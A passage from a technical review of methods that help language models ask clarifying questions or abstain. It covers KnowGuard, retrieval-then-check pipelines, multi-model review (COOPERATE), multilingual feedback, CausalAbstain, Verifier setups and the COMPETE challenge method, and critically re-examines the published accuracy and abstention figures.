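Written reasons seem to have helped mainly by improving the questions. The step that writes the next question normally receives the output of the confidence step. When Li and colleagues hid that output, the versions with reasons were no better at deciding when to ask. Leaving it visible raised accuracy, and raised it more when the output included reasons. In one example, the expert's reason was that the patient had listed her medications but not mentioned any history of liver disease or allergies. Its next question, about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine, followed up on that gap, which a bare "no" would not have identified. The reasons also made the confidence ratings more cautious and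 cut their calibration error by more than a quarter, so they may help models decide when to ask in other setups.

### KnowGuard: looking for the missing evidence first

All of these methods rely on the model's view of its own confidence. Dang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KnowGuard*, have the system look for specific evidence before it decides. They built a map of medical knowledge from over 300 World Health Organization guidelines, with about 22,000 entities, such as drugs and diseases, and more than 100,000 links between them. After each reply from the patient, the system works as follows:

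1. It looks up facts linked to those it has already collected, and searches the map for facts related to the new reply.
2. It ranks them by relevance, by how well they connect to the earlier conversation, and by whether they apply to the patient's group, such as adolescents.
3. It gives the top-ranked facts and the patient's details to GPT-4, which either makes a diagnosis or asks another question.

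For a patient with abdominal pain, the map linked a class of HIV drugs to acute pancreatitis, which led the system to the right diagnosis. A model that only rates its confidence has no such link to prompt a question about HIV treatment.

Dang and colleagues tested the system on 3,061 cases from three datasets. They removed the answer options, so the model had to write its own diagnosis, and a judge model compared it with the reference diagnosis. The table averages the results across the three datasets. In the table, "additions" means written reasons and repeated sampling.

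| Method | Accuracy | Turns | Accuracy with additions | Turns with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit choice | 54.5% | 8.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Number | 58.4% | 2.2 | 61.4% | 4.1 |
| Yes/no | 64.2% | 8.2 | 69.2% | 13.0 |
| Five-point scale | 64.2% | 5.0 | 64.4% | 5.7 |
| KnowGuard | 68.7% | 5.2 | 73.1% | 5.7 |

KnowGuard's published gain of 3.93 percentage points is over the yes/no method with both additions, which took 13 turns, compared with 5.74 for KnowGuard. KnowGuard beat the five-point scale by 8.7 points, and the two took about the same number of turns.

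In the table, yes/no with additions also beats the scale by almost five points, which reverses MediQ's ranking. But yes/no with additions took more than twice as many turns, and a higher cut-off would have made the scale ask more questions too. The two studies therefore don't show which format is better. A fair test would compare the formats' accuracy at the same number of questions.

KnowGuard's lead may be somewhat inflated. Its ranking formula has several adjustable weights, and the main results use the best setting found for each weight on these same three datasets. One weight controls how quickly older evidence loses priority, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered accuracy on one dataset by 4.9 points, which is more than KnowGuard's average lead over yes/no. The map does seem to help. In a simplified version without the ranking step, adding linked facts to retrieved text raised average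 accuracy from 64.5% to 68.6%, with about the same number of turns.

### Stopping before the facts are in

Newer models still tend to ask too little. Huang and colleagues built 5,251 problems with known missing facts, so they can check whether a model collected enough facts to determine the answer. A lucky guess therefore doesn't count as good questioning. The models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, recognized that something was missing but underestimated how much. On logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. Telling them how many facts were missing barely helped them pick the right ones to ask for. They answered the logic problems correctly when given all the missing values, so the failure was in their questioning.

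The same bias appears in ordinary conversation. Luo and colleagues tested ten models on 6,120 dialogues and found that the models tended to answer too early and did worse as the dialogues got longer. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) attributes early answers to training on single exchanges and to rewards for direct answers. Training a model to ask questions only partly helps. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), assistants trained to clarify requests for images asked questions in most conversations, but when free to choose, they stopped before asking all the questions they were allowed.

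Forcing the model to ask a fixed number of questions isn't a good remedy. When Li and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, accuracy fell once the number got too high. A list of required details is safer where the task allows one, because the program can check for them without relying on the model's confidence.

### Abstain, retrieve, and test again

A search tool can take the user's place in the loop. Feng and colleagues tested a short version with a single search:

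1. The model answers without any documents, and the system runs an abstention check. If the answer passes, the system releases it.
2. If it fails, the system fetches a document from Wikipedia, and the model answers again with the document in its prompt.
3. The system runs the check on the new answer and releases it only if it passes. A second failure suggests that the search didn't find anything useful.

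The pipeline used the challenge method as its check, rather than the more-information prompt. With Mistral-7B on MMLU and Knowledge Crosswords, its error rate was between 21.2% and 56.6% lower than those of two simpler systems, one that never searched and one that searched for every question. Neither of these systems appears to have had an option to abstain.

This makes the reductions hard to interpret. An error disappears if the document leads the model to the right answer or if the system withholds the answer. The paper's other results suggest that withholding accounted for most of the reduction in errors on MMLU. Mistral-7B's starting accuracy, calculated from the published scores, is about 50% without documents and 51% with a document for every question. To judge the pipeline, we would also need to know how many right answers it withheld.

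Rerunning the check after a search works only if the document doesn't distort the check. Documents barely affected the challenge method, which answered 30% of MMLU questions without them and 29% with them, while its reliable accuracy fell only from .735 to .720. By the same calculation, a baseline that asks the model for a confidence figure went from answering 48% of the questions to answering 91%, while its reliable accuracy fell from .648 to .515. The documents made Mistral-7B far more confident but hardly more accurate. A builder should therefore test the check separately on questions with documents attached.

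### Searches that can't succeed

Models that ask users too few questions can also search too much. Xie and colleagues gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concerned unknown facts, had false premises, or lacked a necessary detail. The models could make up to ten searches per question. Searching raised their accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but they abstained on only 47.7% of the unanswerable questions, down from 54.7% without searching.

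Much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. For a builder, it matters more that searching didn't help models recognize unanswerable questions. They did worst on questions that were missing a detail, abstaining only 28% of the time without search and 22% with it.

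More searching didn't fix this either. When Xie and colleagues raised the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19 searches, accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and peaked at around seven, while correct abstentions kept falling and the cost kept rising. For most models, wrong attempts at unanswerable questions cost the most, because the models kept searching for something that didn't exist.

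One likely cause is that documents seldom indicate that a question has no answer. Among the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions, only 13–22% contained signs of this, such as a statement of uncertainty or a contradiction of the premise. When all the relevant evidence indicated that a question had no answer, models abstained about 90% of the time or more. When it all seemed to support an answer, they abstained less than 20% of the time. Some of this gap may be due to difficulty, since the two groups contained different questions. Adding ten artificial documents per question, each indicating that the question had no answer, raised correct abstentions by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search tool ranked these documents too low.

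Changes to the prompt worked better. In a comparison of six models, correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 61.5% when the model first had to judge whether the question was answerable, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Examples of good abstentions in the prompt raised correct abstentions further, to 63.4%, with a 1.8-point drop in accuracy. So a system should check for ambiguity and false premises before it searches. The prompt should ask whether any source could settle the question as the user put it, rather than "Do you need more information?", because a "yes" to that would make the system search.

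Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, while its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly after a series of unanswerable ones. A builder who tests only isolated questions will miss this effect.

### When nobody can supply the missing fact

Sometimes the user doesn't have the missing fact either. Yin (2026) tested how models respond in this case in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*. The user asks for help but leaves out everything needed to give it, as in "I analyzed a dataset and think the result is wrong. Help me check it." The system prompt tells the model to say that it lacks enough information, ask for what is missing, and withhold any judgment or advice until it gets it. If the model asks, the program replies that the user can't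 provide more information and wants the model to finish the task with what it has.

Yin ran three such tasks five times on each model. The 7-billion-parameter model kept requesting the information and withheld an answer in 11 of 15 runs. The 14-billion model did so in none, and the 32-billion model in 5. In 12 of its 15 runs, the 14-billion model was told that nothing more was available, and each time it gave analysis or advice without the evidence. A shorter prompt telling the model to refuse when information was insufficient didn't solve the problem. With that prompt, one AI rater counted 2 successes out of 15 for the largest model and the other counted 7.

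These results cover only three tasks and one family of older models, so they can't show how persistence changes with model size. The scoring is also strict, because it counts general troubleshooting advice as a failure even though a user might find it useful. And the user's reply contradicts the system prompt by explicitly telling the model to carry on. By contrast, in the similar case where a user refuses to clarify, Luo and colleagues' benchmark generally allows the model to answer.

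The right rule depends on what the missing fact would change. If a user won't name a budget for a holiday, the system can suggest options at several prices. If a patient can't list their medications, a guess about a safe dose could do serious harm, so the system should continue to withhold the answer. It doesn't help to keep repeating the request in either case.

The program can enforce this itself. Once it has recorded that an essential fact is unavailable, it can return an abstention that names the fact, without giving the model another chance to answer. MediQ's final prompt instead instructs the expert to assume that it has enough information and to choose one of the lettered options. That suits an exam in which a wrong guess carries no penalty, but a builder who copies the loop for real use needs to add a way to abstain at that step.

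## Having other models review the proposed answer

Most of the loops in the last section rely on the answering model to detect missing information. The review method, which Feng and colleagues call COOPERATE, instead relies on reviewers who comment on the proposed answer. A judge model then uses their comments to accept or reject the answer.

### The procedure and its two versions

1. Put the question to the model and record the proposed answer.
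2. Show each of k reviewers the question and the proposed answer, and ask for feedback on whether the answer is correct. The default is three reviewers.
3. Show the judge the question, the proposed answer and all the comments. Ask whether, based on the feedback, the proposed answer is "A. True" or "B. False".
4. Release the answer on A and withhold it on B.

The answering model is also the judge. The probability it gives to "B" works as a graded score, like the probability of "yes" in the more-information prompt.

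In one version, the reviewers are separate models. With three reviewers, this takes five calls: one for the answer, three for the comments and one for the verdict. In the other version, the answering model plays three experts. Before each comment, it writes a short passage of background knowledge about the question, focusing on facts, common sense or mathematics, and the program puts that passage at the top of the review prompt. The passages add three calls, for a total of eight.

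The three experts all draw on the same stored knowledge. Writing a passage first may bring up something the model missed when it answered, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Separate models can sometimes supply such a fact. A result reported for COOPERATE may refer to either the single-model or the multi-model version. *Answering the Wrong Question*, for example, uses one model for all the experts.

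### How the judge reaches a verdict

In one example from Feng and colleagues' paper, the question is who kills Tony at the end of the film *West Side Story*. The model correctly proposed Chino. One reviewer agreed, but two answered Bernardo, who is already dead by then. The judge agreed with those two, rejected the answer and said the correct one was Bernardo. Because the method only allows the judge to withhold answers, the user got no answer. If the judge had also been allowed to correct answers, the system would have replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

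Reviewers can correctly reject an answer even when they don't know the right one. In another example, the question was how much a company owes in utility bills on June 30. The model proposed $7,000. Two of its three expert reviewers argued for $6,000, and the third only called the answer incorrect. The right figure is $10,000, because half of the next $8,000 bill also covers days in June. None of the reviewers worked this out, but they were right to reject $7,000.

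On MMLU, the judge followed the majority of the comments 84.2% of the time. Feng and colleagues inspected ten of the exceptions and found that in eight, the minority comment contained new information. They take this as a benefit of having several comments. But ten is a small sample, and new information isn't necessarily correct, so we can't tell whether the judge's departures from the majority improved its decisions. A developer can check this by having each reviewer end with a true/false verdict and comparing how often the majority and the judge are right. If the judge does no better, the system can skip the call to the judge and use the majority vote.

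The wording of the prompts matters more than Feng and colleagues suggest. They tested three rewordings of the single-model version with Mistral-7B on MMLU and called the method relatively robust. Abstain accuracy was .564 with the original wording and .544, .498 and .504 with the rewordings. Based on the published scores, answering every question would have scored between .50 and .54, and two of the three rewordings did worse than answering every question.

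### Choosing the reviewers

The table shows how the two versions did with ChatGPT, calculated from the published scores as for the prompts in the earlier section. It omits separate reviewers on the propaganda task because those results are unreliable.

| Dataset | Reviewers | Withheld | Wrong among withheld | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | ChatGPT as three experts | 36% | 52% | 16% |
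| | Separate models | 35% | 44% | 22% |
| Knowledge Crosswords | ChatGPT as three experts | 59% | 54% | 21% |
| | Separate models | 66% | 43% | 34% |
| HellaSwag | ChatGPT as three experts | 55% | 50% | 12% |
| | Separate models | 40% | 50% | 21% |
| Propaganda | ChatGPT as three experts | 81% | 72% | 32% |

For the single-model version on Knowledge Crosswords, the printed effective reliability of .175 doesn't fit the other three scores, which imply .239, so the table uses those three instead. The HellaSwag figures are approximate, because the F1 recomputed from them differs from the printed F1 by about .01.

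On MMLU, ChatGPT's three experts picked out errors much better than self-reflection did. With self-reflection, 39% of withheld answers and 25% of released ones were wrong. On Knowledge Crosswords, the two methods performed almost identically, although self-reflection takes two calls and the experts take eight. Even on MMLU, the experts' review brought only a small gain when right and wrong answers count equally. Per 1,000 questions, it withheld about 188 wrong answers and 172 right ones, which raised abstain accuracy from .710 to .726.

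The weaker models did better with separate reviewers. On MMLU, Mistral-7B's abstain accuracy was .564 when it reviewed itself and .712 when other models reviewed it. LLaMA2-70B scored .550 with self-review and .676 with other reviewers. It would have scored .60 by answering every question, so self-review made it worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that the single-model version needs a strong model because it has many steps. Another likely reason is that reviewers help when they have more knowledge than the model they review. ChatGPT was the strongest of the three models, so it had less to gain from the others.

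A reviewer stronger than the answering model could answer the question itself. With separate reviewers, Mistral-7B answered 57% of the MMLU questions and got 69% of those right, while ChatGPT on its own answered all of them and got about 70% right. The system already calls every reviewer on every question, so using the strongest model to answer would add little computation. Review is most useful when the reviewers have different knowledge from the answering model, rather than just more of it.

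### Comments in several languages

A model's knowledge may also vary by language. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), one model comments on its own answer in three languages and then judges the answer from those comments. The review prompt is nearly the same as before, but also specifies the language to use.

They compared four ways of choosing the languages: the question's own language three times, English three times, three random languages, or the three languages most closely related to the question's. The program finds related languages using a database that describes each language by features such as syntax, sounds and location. The printed formula for the "distance" between two languages measures similarity, so anyone implementing it should pick the languages with the highest values, not the lowest.

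The test questions were machine translations of MMLU and HellaSwag. The table gives the average abstain accuracy for seven languages with little training data, including Bengali, Tamil and Nepali. Aya-13B is a small model built for many languages.

| Language of the comments | Aya-13B, MMLU | GPT-4, MMLU | Aya-13B, HellaSwag | GPT-4, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the question | .551 | .613 | .501 | .478 |
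| English | .599 | .617 | .527 | .421 |
| Random | .583 | .631 | .551 | .457 |
| Related | .635 | .678 | .577 | .592 |

Comments in related languages did best in all four columns. Since the rest of the procedure was the same, the choice of language explains the gain. Aya-13B also did best with related languages when the question was in a well-resourced language, scoring .631 on MMLU against .611 with comments in English. GPT-4 did not improve on MMLU, scoring .785 with related languages against .789 with English.

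GPT-4 also classified how the comments on each question related to one another. Comments in a single language tended to repeat each other, while comments in related languages conflicted more often. The system's decisions were most accurate when the comments conflicted. This may be because a conflict exposes a gap in the model's knowledge, though questions that produce conflicts may also differ in other ways.

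Switching to Aya-13B for the comments on GPT-4's answers raised abstain accuracy in the seven languages from .678 to .715, but lowered it in well-resourced languages. So a much smaller model can be a useful reviewer where it has knowledge that the larger one lacks.

### CausalAbstain: deciding whether feedback should count

Comments in a language the model knows poorly may be wrong and mislead the judge. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, proposed a rule for when to ignore them:

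1. Ask the model three times, without any feedback, whether the proposed answer is true or false.
2. For each feedback language, generate a comment and a verdict three times.
3. Convert each set of three verdicts into a probability that the answer is true.
4. Measure how far the no-feedback probability is from 50%. This is the direct effect, meaning how firmly the model judges the answer without help.
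5. For each language, measure how far the feedback moves that probability. This is the indirect effect.
6. If the direct effect is at least as large as the indirect effect in every language, take the majority of the no-feedback verdicts. Otherwise, take the majority of all the verdicts given with feedback, across all languages.

The distances are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. The conversion in step 3 pulls the probabilities toward 50%, so three "true" verdicts out of three give 73%, and two out of three give 58%.

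In one example, a model was given a question in Chinese about the smallest value of b that satisfies an equation. It answered 6, but the correct value is 11. Without feedback, most of the model's verdicts on its answer were "true". With feedback in Chinese, two out of three verdicts rejected the answer, and the system abstained.

As published, the rule always gives the same decision as a simple majority vote over the verdicts with feedback. Suppose the no-feedback verdicts lean toward "true", at 58%. To reverse the decision, the feedback has to push the probability below 50%, say to 42%. That is a shift of 16 points, while 58% is only 8 points from 50%. Any reversal has to cross 50%, so the indirect effect is always the larger one and the feedback counts. If no language reverses the verdict, the majorities with and without feedback agree, and it doesn't matter which one the system uses.

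Sun and colleagues tested that simple vote as a separate variant. On HellaSwag, its score matched the full method's to three decimal places in 11 of 16 combinations of model and language, as this argument predicts. But on MMLU, the full method scored .545 and the vote .522 with Aya-13B, and .567 and .550 with ChatGPT. The published rule can't produce these gaps if both variants used the same verdicts. They might come from separate random runs or from code that differs from the description.

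The full method beat the strongest competing method in four of six settings. With GPT-4o, average abstain accuracy across eight languages was .738 on MMLU, compared with .725 for the earlier multilingual method, and .754 on HellaSwag, compared with .730. Ignoring feedback was clearly worse with both models tested that way. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from .567 to .536 on MMLU and from .583 to .514 on HellaSwag. A builder can still start with the majority vote, without calculating effects.

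A later paper, *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), found little benefit on four English benchmarks. It compared these methods with plain prompting on GPT-4.1 and also tested a baseline from Feng and colleagues. The paper's name for this baseline, "LLM collaboration", could mean either the review method or the challenge method. The table shows overall accuracy, which counts right answers to answerable questions and abstentions on unanswerable ones.

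| Benchmark | Plain prompting | LLM collaboration | Multilingual feedback | CausalAbstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | .838 | .840 | .853 | .845 |
| KUQ (questions with no known answer) | .748 | .733 | .738 | .741 |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | .620 | .624 | .624 | .627 |
| MMLU with abstention labels | .642 | .687 | .683 | .688 |

Only the MMLU version shows a clear gain, and a majority vote over repeated samples did about as well there, at .682. The gain also came with lower accuracy on answerable questions, which fell from 86% to 74% as LLM collaboration raised correct abstentions from 42% to 63%. Nguyen and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had little reason to tune the others. English also has the most training data, so feedback in other languages may add less.

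### A Verifier with the power to abstain

In a more recent study, *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) let one reviewer make the final decision. Their test has 2,079 items that combine text with images, split into 553 science and engineering questions with pictures (Abstain-MMMU) and 1,526 questions about long documents (Abstain-MMLongBench-Doc). They made about 45% of the items unanswerable by masking or blurring images, hiding pages, altering figures or rewriting questions.

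The procedure has two main roles:

1. A Reasoner reads the question and the evidence and proposes an answer with an explanation.
2. A Verifier reads the same material along with the proposed answer. It approves the answer or replaces it with "I Don't Know".
3. In the version with up to three rounds, the Verifier can also request a revision and explain what is wrong. If it still objects in the last round, the system abstains.

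The Verifier's prompt tells it to look for missing evidence, ambiguity and unsupported reasoning. The prompt also pushes it toward abstention with the warning that "incorrect approval is worse than abstaining".

The table shows the share of answerable questions the system answered correctly, followed by the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. The strong warning and the evidence-first prompt are single-model alternatives without a Verifier.

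| Setup | Abstain-MMMU | Long documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone, standard prompt | 68.3% / 4.9% | 62.9% / 2.0% |
| GPT-5 with Verifier, one pass | 53.6% / 61.7% | 55.8% / 69.4% |
| GPT-5 with Verifier, up to three rounds | 59.1% / 45.8% | 60.1% / 48.9% |
| GPT-5 alone, strong warning | 61.8% / 37.2% | 61.2% / 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, standard prompt | 60.7% / 1.2% | 67.3% / 17.0% |
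| Claude with Verifier, one pass | 38.2% / 82.9% | 46.2% / 85.2% |
| Claude with Verifier, up to three rounds | 39.3% / 77.8% | 46.1% / 83.0% |
| Claude alone, strong warning | 59.7% / 41.7% | 64.6% / 71.2% |
| Claude alone, evidence-first prompt | 64.3% / 62.8% | 46.4% / 82.8% |

Without a Verifier, GPT-5 and Claude answered nearly every unanswerable picture question. With one, they abstained on more of them, but the share of answerable questions they answered correctly fell by 15 points for GPT-5 and 22 for Claude. For the third model tested, the open model Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, correct abstentions on picture questions rose from 4.0% to 56.2%, while correct answers to answerable ones fell from 50.0% to 36.0%.

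These figures make the Verifier look worse than it was, because Madhusudhan and colleagues count every abstention on an answerable question as a mistake. According to their published abstention rates, Claude with the Verifier withheld about 150 answers to the 300 answerable picture questions, but it gave only about 67 fewer right answers than before. The other 83 or so abstentions replaced wrong answers, so they were correct by Feng and colleagues' definition. GPT-5's Verifier was worse at singling out wrong answers. It added about 62 abstentions on answerable questions, and roughly 44 of them replaced right answers.

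Whether the Verifier is worth using depends on how many unanswerable questions the system gets. On the answerable picture questions, GPT-5's effective reliability fell from .38 to .29 with the Verifier. Its gain on the unanswerable ones, where any answer counts as wrong, made up for this loss once they were about 14% of the total. Claude's effective reliability on the answerable questions rose from .21 to .26, so its Verifier helped at any proportion. Results from a test where nearly half the items are unanswerable may not apply to a system that gets few such questions.

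### Extra rounds and simpler prompts

Extra rounds didn't help GPT-5 or Claude. GPT-5 recovered some right answers but lost about 16 points of correct abstention on the pictures and 20 on the documents, possibly because a request for revision gives the Reasoner another chance to write a convincing answer to an unanswerable question. When Madhusudhan and colleagues combined both kinds of accuracy into a single score, one pass matched or beat several rounds for GPT-5 and Claude on both datasets. Qwen's score on the documents improved slightly with extra rounds, from .171 to .200, where 1 is perfect.

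The abstentions came from the Verifier, which overrode the Reasoner in 27–52% of cases. When Madhusudhan and colleagues removed the Verifier, correct abstentions fell back below 10%.

But adding a strong warning to the prompt achieved much of the same effect. The warning states that wrong answers could have extreme consequences and that the user will be imprisoned and fined for the model's mistakes. It also instructs the model to say "I Don't Know" unless it is very confident. With this warning, Claude abstained on 71.2% of the unanswerable document questions, up from 17.0%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by less than 3 points. The Verifier raised abstention to 85.2% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 21 points. A plainer instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient might work without the threats, but the study doesn't separate their effect from that of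 the permission to abstain.

The evidence-first prompt instructs the model to identify which evidence is present and which is missing before deciding whether to answer. On the picture questions, Claude's combined score with this prompt was .334, higher than the best Verifier setup for any model (.287). Ordinary step-by-step reasoning had almost no effect, with correct abstentions at 1.6%, so the improvement seems to come from the instruction to look for missing evidence.

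On the documents, Madhusudhan and colleagues give the Verifier a higher combined score than the evidence-first prompt (.383 against .284). That comparison favors the Verifier, because they took its best result from six prompt combinations, including some with the strong warning, but tested the evidence-first prompt only without the warning. With the standard prompt, the two score almost the same. The Verifier gets 46.2% and 85.2%, and the evidence-first prompt, which needs only one call, gets 46.4% and 82.8%.

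Both approaches depend on recognizing that evidence is insufficient, which is much harder in some cases than in others. With the strong warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude alone abstained on 86.4% of the document questions where the evidence had been removed, but only 37.6% of those where a false caption contradicted intact evidence. The lower rate may partly reflect how the questions were labeled, since a reader could reasonably trust the document over the caption. On the pictures, it abstained on 78.5% of questions rewritten to be impossible to answer and 26.2% of those with masked or cropped images. A builder should therefore test a Verifier on partly damaged and contradictory evidence as well as on missing pages.

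### Newer tests of reviewers and judges

Newer models have superseded GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these percentages don't describe current systems. Other 2026 studies help in designing the review, though their models are also no longer the strongest.

One study suggests keeping reviewers' comments separate until the judge reads them. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same search results and asked them to settle 1,189 yes/no questions about real events. When the models answered independently and the program weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy was 83.4%, one percentage point above the best single model. When they read each other's answers and could revise their own, accuracy fell to about 76%, below every model on its own. Kota attributes the drop to confident but mistaken models persuading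 the others. It may also help to have reviewers answer the question before they see the proposed answer.

Independent answers also allow a simple abstention rule, which is to answer only when all the models agree with high confidence. Kota found that answers were 97.9% accurate when all three models did so, which happened on 47% of questions. Answers to the other 53% would have been right about 71% of the time, judging by overall accuracy. Withholding them would stop about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions and lose 37 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. Kota proposes sending these questions to people instead, which avoids losing the right answers.

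Adding judges can be expensive relative to the improvement. *EARS* (Xie, Lu et al., 2026) tested models that judge when part of a Shopify assistant should abstain. On 1,202 requests labeled by people, the cheapest single judge had an accuracy of 90.4%. A consensus of four judges reached 93.1% and raised precision from 90.5% to 96.2%, but it cost 20 times as much. The accuracy and precision figures may be somewhat high because the team had refined the judges' instructions on the same requests.

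A reviewer can also collect its own evidence instead of relying on what the answering model saw. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that checks whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer or phone. It inspects the application before reaching a verdict, and it can decline to give one. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, it gave a verdict in 82% of cases and was right in 95.1% of those. A plain judge that ruled on every case was right 78.4% of the time. The new verifier's accuracy over all cases, which is the fairer comparison, was 90.5%, so most of its lead doesn't come from skipping hard cases. It also approved failed tasks in 7.7% of cases, compared with 15.4% for the plain judge.

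## Challenging the answer with conflicting passages

In the challenge method, which Feng and colleagues call COMPETE, the program shows the answering model a text that supports a different answer, asks the question again, and notes whether the answer changes. Unlike the review method, this method uses no judge. The method assumes that a model will keep an answer it knows despite conflicting information, but drop one it has little confidence in.

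### The procedure

1. Put the question to the model and record the proposed answer.
2. Choose k other answers, three by default. For a multiple-choice question, the program picks at random from the options the model didn't choose. For an open question, a model proposes an alternative.
3. For each alternative, have a model write a "knowledge paragraph" about it. This is the challenge passage.
4. Put one challenge passage above the question and have the original model answer again. Do this separately for each passage, so that the model never sees two at once.
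5. Compare each new answer with the proposed one. Abstain if the answer changed in most cases, which with three passages means at least two.

The prompt in step 4 tells the model to answer with the knowledge provided, but to "feel free to ignore irrelevant or wrong information". Without that permission, a model that switched answers might only be following instructions. Even with it, some switches may come from following instructions rather than from doubt, because the prompt labels the passage "Knowledge" and begins by telling the model to use it.

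The printed template needs changes before use. It covers only one alternative and abstains after one change, while the repetition and majority vote appear only in the paper's main text. It also compares answers by exact match, which works for option letters. On an open question, exact match would count a switch from "the US" to "the United States" as a change, so the program needs to compare meanings. With three alternatives, a multiple-choice question takes seven calls: one for the proposed answer, three for the passages and three for the new answers.

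### How an answer holds or gives way

Each of the paper's examples shows one of the three passages. In the simplest example, the question is what a driver should do at a flashing red traffic light, and the options are to stop, speed up, proceed with caution or honk the horn. The challenge passage describes honking as an important rule that drivers must follow. Given this passage, the model still answered "stop".

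Another question is why people call the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen's theory of law "pure". The right option is that he separated law from religion, ethics, sociology and history. The challenge passage supports a different option, that he discussed law purely in terms of justice. The model switched to that option, and Feng and colleagues treat the switch as a sign that it should abstain.

The passage is a poor argument for the answer it supports. It begins with the claim about justice, but then explains that Kelsen separated law from religion, ethics, sociology and history, which is the right option almost word for word. The model still switched to the answer in the opening claim. The published example omits the model's first answer, so we can't tell whether the switch counted toward withholding a right answer or catching a wrong one. Either way, the switch shows that the model's knowledge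 of Kelsen was weak, but not whether its first answer was wrong.

The model can also keep a wrong answer after reading a conflicting passage. Asked how long a day lasts on the Moon from one sunrise to the next, it answered 24 hours, but the right option is 29 Earth days. The challenge passage supports "about 18 years", although it also mentions that the Moon takes about 27.3 Earth days to rotate. After reading it, the model again answered 24 hours. The system will release this answer unless the model changes it in response to both of the other passages.

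### What the majority rule measures

For a multiple-choice question with four options, three challenge passages can each support one of the options the model didn't choose. All three then support wrong answers if the model's answer is right, but one supports the correct answer if the model is wrong.

An ideal reader is a model that changes its answer only when a passage supports the truth. It never drops a right answer, and it changes a wrong one for only one passage in three. That falls short of a majority, so the check never triggers and the system releases the wrong answer. To catch an error, at least one false passage has to move the model. The rule therefore measures how easily the model is swayed rather than whether its answer is right.

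How often the rule withholds right and wrong answers depends on how easily false passages change the model's answer. Suppose a false passage changes the answer with probability s, a true one always does, and the passages act independently. The system withholds a right answer when at least two of three false passages change it, which has probability 3s² − 2s³. It withholds a wrong answer when at least one of two false passages changes it, which has probability 2s − s².

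| Chance that a false passage changes the answer | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 16% | 44% |
| 33% | 26% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 84% | 94% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap between the last two columns is 2s(1 − s)², which peaks at 30 percentage points when s is one third. On these assumptions, the check works best for a model that accepts one false passage in three, and becomes less effective as that rate falls.

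A wider gap is possible only if the model is easier to sway on questions it gets wrong, as the method assumes. ChatGPT's results on MMLU support this assumption. The published scores imply that the system withheld 54% of its right answers and 94% of its wrong ones, a gap of 40 points. Letting s vary from question to question can't explain this, because the gap can't exceed 30 points at any value of s, so ChatGPT must have been easier to sway where it was wrong. But it was also very easy to sway where it was right, because each false passage would have to succeed about half the time for the system to withhold 54% of right answers.

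Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) found similar evidence in a separate study, *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The model saw one candidate at a time and judged whether it was correct. The researchers added up its confidence across the candidates, after discounting duplicates. Since only one answer can be right, a coherent model's total should be no more than about 1. The totals were higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly, so it accepted rival answers more readily there. But a substantial share of the questions it had answered correctly also had totals above 1. The researchers attribute this to educated guesses, which can be right even when the model is unsure. The test used bare claims rather than whole passages, so it differs from a challenge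 with conflicting passages, but the overlap in totals between right and wrong answers would lead to the same mistake of withholding a right answer.

Changing the number of switches required to abstain doesn't remove the problem. If the system abstained after any switch, it would make no mistakes with the ideal reader, but it would withhold about 88% of right answers with a model that switches for half of all false passages. The best cut-off depends on how easily false passages sway the model, which has to be measured on a tuning set.

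The result also depends on how the program picks alternatives. If it draws each one independently, the same option can come up twice. The passage supporting the true answer would then appear at least twice in 26% of cases where the first answer is wrong, and the ideal reader would abstain in those cases. If a question has ten options and the program picks three distinct alternatives, the true answer is among them only a third of the time. A builder should log which options the program drew and whether the answer changed.

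### The 2024 results

Feng and colleagues report that their methods beat the strongest existing method in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This comparison uses only reliable accuracy and takes the best result from the challenge method and the two versions of the review method. The challenge method had the highest reliable accuracy on MMLU for all three models, and on Knowledge Crosswords and HellaSwag for ChatGPT.

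As calculated earlier, ChatGPT reached a reliable accuracy of .947 on MMLU by answering only about 34% of the questions and withholding correct answers to another 38%. The table gives the same calculation for the other settings, except Mistral-7B on the propaganda task, where the printed scores are inconsistent with each other.

| Dataset | Model | Withheld | Wrong among withheld | Wrong among answered |
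|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mistral-7B | 70% | 60% | 27% |
| | LLaMA2-70B | 74% | 47% | 22% |
| | ChatGPT | 66% | 42% | 5% |
| Knowledge Crosswords | Mistral-7B | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| | LLaMA2-70B | 77% | 74% | 68% |
| | ChatGPT | 95% | 42% | 13% |
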